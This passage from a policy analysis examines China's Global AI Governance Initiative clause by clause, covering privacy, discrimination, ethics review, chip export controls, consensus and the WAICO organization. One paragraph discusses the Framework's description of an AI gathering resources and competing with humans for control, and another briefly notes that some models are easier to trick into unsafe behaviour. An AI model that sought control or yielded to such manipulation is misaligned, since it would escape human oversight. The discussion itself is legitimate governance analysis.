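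That sign is weak, because the same two Chinese terms are standard categories in the Framework, and Xi may have just been using his regulators' vocabulary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which compares the first two versions, shows that the Framework also puts runaway AI in the "secondary" category, along with job losses and energy use.

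Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives the speech more weight in the same DigiChina forum. Lu argues that Chinese leaders saw the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. Now that China has models near the frontier, Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", though it could be opportunistic and may not lead to action.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, reads version 2.0 of the framework as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

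The Framework is better evidence of such concern than the speech. It describes a system that gathers resources and competes with people for control, which is close to what alignment researchers fear. The Framework attributes this behavior to self-awareness, though few of those researchers consider self-awareness necessary. Xi's sentence is too short to show whether he had that danger in mind or more ordinary malfunctions. The Framework also uses the same word, 失控, for terrorists using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons, which is human misuse.

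The general principle also has support outside China. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham addressed governments, which the human control passage in clause 5 does not name.

### Clause 6: the word "illegal"

Clause 6 calls on countries to "gradually" improve their laws and to ensure privacy and data security when developing and using AI. It opposes theft, tampering, leaking and "other illegal collection and use of personal information". The word "illegal" (非法) makes the clause's scope depend on national law, so it does not cover collection that the law permits, however extensive.

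China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats state bodies differently from companies. A company usually needs a person's consent or another legal ground, such as a contract, and fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. State bodies do not need consent for data they require for their statutory duties, but Article 34 requires them to stay within their legal powers and collect no more than those duties require. Article 35 requires them to notify people about the data use unless doing so would hinder their work. If they break these rules, Article 68 makes a higher authority or the data regulators responsible for ordering a correction.

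Suppose police in a Chinese city feed residents' travel records into an AI system that predicts who will join a protest. If the police are acting within their statutory powers and telling residents would hinder them, they don't have to notify residents or get their consent. The collection is then legal, so clause 6 doesn't rule it out, though it would rule out a hacker stealing the same records from the police.

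Most data protection laws make some allowance for the police and security services, so the exception is not unique to China. But people in the EU can ask independent courts to test such laws against a charter of fundamental rights, while clause 6 offers no standard above national law. A model AI law that scholars at Nanjing University proposed in April 2026 has a similar weakness. It bans only "unlawful" large-scale surveillance, according to Concordia AI, although separate articles constrain the state's use of AI.

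The clause is stricter in countries with stricter laws. When Italy's regulator declared DeepSeek's processing of personal data unlawful, that processing became something China says it opposes. Chinese rules for companies can also be demanding. IAPP's *China rolls out new AI governance, data protection measures* reports that Chinese financial regulators prohibit using personal information as training data.

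### Clause 7: discrimination and minority languages

Clause 7 lists ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender as grounds of discrimination. It applies to data collection, algorithm design, technology development, and the development and application of products. Unlike the human control passage in clause 5, it covers those who use AI as well as those who build it, because it includes "application".

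The list of grounds ends in "etc." (等), and China's own rules on generative AI, issued three months before the Initiative, suggest what that could include. They contain the same four grounds and add region, age, occupation and health. Neither list includes language or political opinion. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China ratified in 2001, includes both, so there is a reasonable case for including them here, though clause 7 does not oblige a government to accept it.

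ASPI's findings on China's minorities show why language matters. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, so posts in these languages can escape automated censorship. Companies have little reason to improve the models' performance in these languages, since China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, and not all of them use their group's language. The state has therefore been paying for the improvements.

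Their main example is a laboratory that the education ministry established at Minzu University of China in Beijing in 2023. It develops models in all four languages, and its research priorities include monitoring public opinion online. It plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyze text, pictures and video, track topics and give early warnings. The laboratory also wants to apply this work to Belt and Road countries, some of which have communities that speak the same languages.

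On its website, the laboratory says the monitoring is vital to national stability because people with "ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity, which can escalate into serious incidents. Officials have also presented language technology as a benefit to minorities. When a state translation bureau released speech and translation software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, a deputy director of the State Ethnic Affairs Commission said the software "built bridges" between cultures.

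For this part of the report, Ryan and colleagues relied on such websites, official announcements and procurement notices, and they acknowledge that the evidence is partial. They tested models only for a separate chapter on censored images. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the report, but the most important statements come from the Chinese institutions themselves. These statements are good evidence of what the laboratory is for, but much weaker evidence of how well its systems work or what happens to people whose posts they flag.

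Clause 7 doesn't define "biases" or "discrimination", so whether this breaches it depends on how those words are read. China's government already monitors posts in Chinese, so it could argue that it is extending the same treatment to everyone. But the laboratory selects its targets by ethnic region and treats ethnic unity as the thing at risk, which makes ethnicity part of the system's design. On an ordinary reading, that is the kind of bias the clause tells developers to avoid. The government could still answer that the clause prohibits prejudice, not security work.

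Wang sees a wider gap between China's words and its conduct, noting that China joined a 2025 BRICS statement calling for respect for linguistic and ethnic diversity and for less bias in AI.

### Clauses 8 and 10: ethics review and AI that monitors AI

Clause 8 calls for ethics rules, accountability and a system of ethical review, but does not say who should be accountable to whom. It also protects the "legitimate rights and interests" (合法权益) of "various groups". "Lawful" would be a closer translation than the English version's "legitimate", and it raises the same problem as "illegal" in clause 6, because a government can decide which interests are lawful.

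Ten Chinese government bodies issued measures on 2 April 2026 to put ethics review into practice. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies have to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-critical uses, need a second review by outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*. An institution's own committee can approve other projects, so the effectiveness of those reviews depends heavily on how willing the committee is to turn down its colleagues.

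Clause 10 supports technology for governing AI, including the use of AI to prevent AI risks. For example, the Framework's "safety guardrails" combine fixed rules with models trained to recognize harmful material, and they check both user inputs and the main model's outputs. A guardrail might block a request for help with a nerve agent, or stop a model from revealing someone's personal data.

The same technique can block a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ryan and colleagues found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance already sell AI censorship tools to smaller Chinese companies that must comply with content rules. Clause 10 does not limit the risks that such technology may address, so a government can count these tools as AI governance too.

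## Equal access, opposition to blocs, and the role of the United Nations

Clauses 4, 9 and 11 deal with relations between governments: who may build AI, how countries should agree on common rules, and where they should discuss them. The Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is milder than the official English in clause 4 and slightly warmer in clause 11:

| Clause | Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
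|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 鼓励 | encourage | call for |
| 4 | 恶意阻挠 | maliciously obstruct | obstruct |
| 4 | 恶意阻断 | maliciously cut off | disrupting |
| 11 | 积极支持 | actively support | support |

### Clause 4: an equal right to AI

Under clause 4, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" (社会制度) is the usual Chinese term for whether a country is socialist or capitalist, so a country does not lose the right by having a communist government. Because the right belongs to countries rather than people, a government that bans a foreign chatbot at home does not breach it.

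The clause does not specify what countries owe each other. An equal right to develop AI could mean only that no country may forbid another to do so, or it could mean that countries with the best chips have to sell them. China and the United States disagree about which of these the right requires.

### The American chip controls

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the text must have been nearly finished by then, but the original controls had been in force for a year.

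The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800, which was as powerful as its banned A100 but had a slower connection. The 2023 update closed this loophole by dropping the connection criterion and limiting "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A800 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the new limit of 4,800.

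The update also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to stop companies there from passing chips on to China. These included Kazakhstan, Laos and Vietnam, which later signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

The three complaints in clause 4 all correspond to American policy:

- **"Ideological lines"** fits groups based on shared political values, such as the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to "democratic values" in 2020.
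- **"Exclusive groups"** fits the arrangement under which Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chip machinery, adopted similar export controls in 2023.
- **"Unilateral coercive measures"** fits the American controls themselves, which Washington imposed without UN authority.

American officials defended the restrictions on chip sales by arguing that China could use advanced AI to plan military operations, design weapons and conduct electronic warfare. China also encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with its armed forces, so a seller can't be sure that a chip bought for a university will stay there. On this view, the United States is only declining to equip a rival's military, which any country may do.

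However, the controls also cover chips that companies in other countries make with American technology. Washington therefore also stops a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling them to China, which is closer to obstruction than to a refusal to sell. The security argument became harder to sustain in December 2025, when President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200's performance is more than three times the 2023 limit, and the payment doesn't reduce the chip's military value. Supporters of the sale replied that Nvidia had better chips by then and that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American ones, but that argument concerns commercial advantage as much as security.

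On the day Xi announced the Initiative, China's commerce ministry responded to the update by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi likewise called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not explain how to tell a real security concern from an overstretched one.

The Chinese text includes the word 恶意 ("maliciously"), so Washington could reply that it fears Chinese weapons and bears no malice toward Chinese AI. That defence fails under the English text, which opposes obstruction whatever the motive.

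The controls seem to have slowed China down. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits them with helping keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

### Open models

Clause 4 also promotes open-source AI, an area where Chinese companies have done more than their American rivals. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released capable open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

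Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, sees a commercial strategy in these releases. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, García Herrero argues that China wants open-weight models to become the global default so that American companies are less able to charge high prices. The strategy also keeps Chinese companies from charging much, and García Herrero doubts they can keep competing without profits. Countries that use the models still benefit from them, whatever the motive.

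Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, says in DigiChina's forum that the releases might not last because training costs keep rising and more capable models are more dangerous to give away. But Schaefer took Xi's praise of open source in Shanghai as a sign that China isn't ready to abandon it.

Official wording on open source has become more cautious. The Initiative supported open source without conditions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities. A year later, the Shanghai conference asked countries to encourage open source "in a responsible manner", protect intellectual property and "respect the independent choices of enterprises", according to Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*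 (2026). That wording allows a company to keep its best model closed.

### China's own export controls

Chinese officials have also considered limiting foreign access to the country's top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that they discussed this idea and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

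On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in the meantime. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the controls would apply:

| Activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code | Banned |
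| Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
| Releasing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Offering a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Sharing technology that is already public | Not covered |

Under these rules, foreign users would keep most of what they now have. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television.

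The justification is very close to the American one. The commerce ministry argued that hostile groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure and the defence industry, that other major economies also have controls, and that the measures do not target any country. The American controls differ in that they do target China, and they also restrict hardware that Chinese companies struggle to replace. But China has now accepted that a country may restrict AI exports on its own authority to protect its security. It can still object that the American controls go too far, but not simply that they are unilateral.

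China's export controls on metals are harder to reconcile with clause 4. Since August 2023, China has required licences to export gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. The ban was a unilateral measure against a named country and disrupted a supply chain, although neither metal is central to AI processors.

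### Clause 9: consensus and its costs

Clause 9 proposes that countries make rules through wide participation, consensus and gradual steps. The Chinese for consensus, 协商一致, is also the UN's standard Chinese term for adopting a decision without a vote because no state formally objects. One government can therefore block a rule by objecting. The clause also requires "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which gives governments grounds for not following rules they have already accepted.

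Suppose most countries want developers to publish safety tests of their most powerful models. If one government objects, the proposal fails. To win that government over, the others might agree that developers should publish tests "in accordance with national practice". Every country could accept this wording, because a country whose practice is to publish nothing would not have to change.

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva show how slow consensus can be. They began in 2014, and by the time of the Initiative they had produced eleven non-binding principles and no treaty. The General Assembly can move faster because it can vote. In February 2026, it appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI even though the United States, which could have blocked the appointments under a strict consensus rule, voted against them.

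There is still a good case for consensus. A rule that the United States or China rejected would have little effect on the companies that build the most capable models, and consensus gives small countries some protection against rules written by large ones. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that effective governance "seeks common ground on the basis of acknowledged difference" and doesn't require every country to copy one model. But neither Yao nor clause 9 identifies a minimum that every country should meet.

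Clause 9 also encourages "active involvement from multiple stakeholders", meaning companies, researchers and civil groups as well as governments. Non-government groups help make decisions in some internet bodies, but the clause does not give them a vote or specify whose agreement counts toward consensus, and it protects only differences between countries. The Action Plan encourages companies to exchange experience and think tanks to build forums, but leaves decisions to governments.

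Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, told CEIAS that China consistently favours the more intergovernmental parts of the Global Digital Compact over the Internet Governance Forum. The Compact is a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, and companies and civil groups have a larger role in the Forum.

### Clause 11: what the UN has done

Clause 11 calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, aid to narrow the gap in AI, and, in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This wording clearly places the discussions at the UN but leaves open whether the institution would be there too. In the Chinese, "within the UN framework" comes before both "discuss" and "establish", so it could apply to either or both.

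The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how an institution could satisfy the looser reading. Governments adopted its statute at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956, but the agency is a separate organization that has its own treaty and reports to the UN.

China first followed up on clause 11 with a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which is a much milder version of clause 4's complaint. It does not create an institution or a fund. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, adds that China and Zambia now co-chair a group that brings together about eighty countries and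 UN bodies for seminars on the subject.

The 2025 Action Plan is more specific about aid. It encourages leading countries to set up joint laboratories, train people, build data sets and create platforms for recognizing each other's safety assessments, but it offers no budget or deadlines. It describes the UN as the "main channel" and supports two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It does not repeat the proposal for an institution to govern AI.

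The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI, while the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Neither covers military AI or can impose rules. Both fit clause 11's support for UN discussions, but neither is an institution that governs AI.

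### WAICO

China had meanwhile begun to build its own organization, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on the day China published the Action Plan, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", so it is not a UN body, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

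WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open source.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members and said China had been the first to ratify. The organization was still being set up.

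### Is WAICO an exclusive group?

WAICO is open to all countries, as Yao emphasizes. Its members, which include Iran, Indonesia, Serbia and Georgia, don't share an ideology. Clause 4 opposes stopping others from developing AI, and there is no sign that WAICO's members have tried to do this.

In October, however, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to make it easier to export technology for cooperation between WAICO members. A country that stays out could therefore wait longer for the same technology. This falls well short of obstruction, but it gives governments a reason to join even if they dislike China's views on governance.

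UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This links WAICO to China's 2023 proposals but does not mean it came out of UN discussions. Guterres also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO offers such a seat, but it has only about a fifth as many members as the UN, and the United States is not one of them.

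Caster objects that WAICO can gain influence without replacing other institutions. Caster argues that it can train officials, set standards and bring governments together until China's approach, including state control of information, seems normal, and that members can then promote this approach in more important forums. Two months before the signing, Basu similarly predicted that China would build agreement inside WAICO and use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

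EU members also coordinate in this way, so the practice is not unusual. Caster and Basu worry about the content of the positions. Basu also noted that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but that is no longer true. Still, signing up for training and technology doesn't commit a government to China's views on censorship. Basu expects most developing countries to keep working with several powers at once, which remains plausible.

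Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a maker of rules. To Blablová it looks like an "institutionalized container" for things China already does with individual countries. The aid Xi announced in Shanghai supports this view:

- 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years
- AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League
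- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries

China could provide all of this without WAICO, and Xi presented it as China's own contribution. It is also modest, since the training amounts to 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. Blablová adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do some good if it encouraged stricter testing.

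Blablová's account fits the evidence best for now, because WAICO has not yet made any rules. WAICO serves clause 11's aim of helping developing countries, but it bypasses the UN discussions through which the clause proposed setting up a new institution.

China has also opened a channel that excludes developing countries. In September 2026, it set up an AI dialogue with the United States and a way for the two governments to contact each other about incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. When a journalist asked whether this marked a shift toward the American approach, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo also called the dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good. Direct talks are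 compatible with clause 9, which encourages "policy communication", but they don't include the other 191 UN members.
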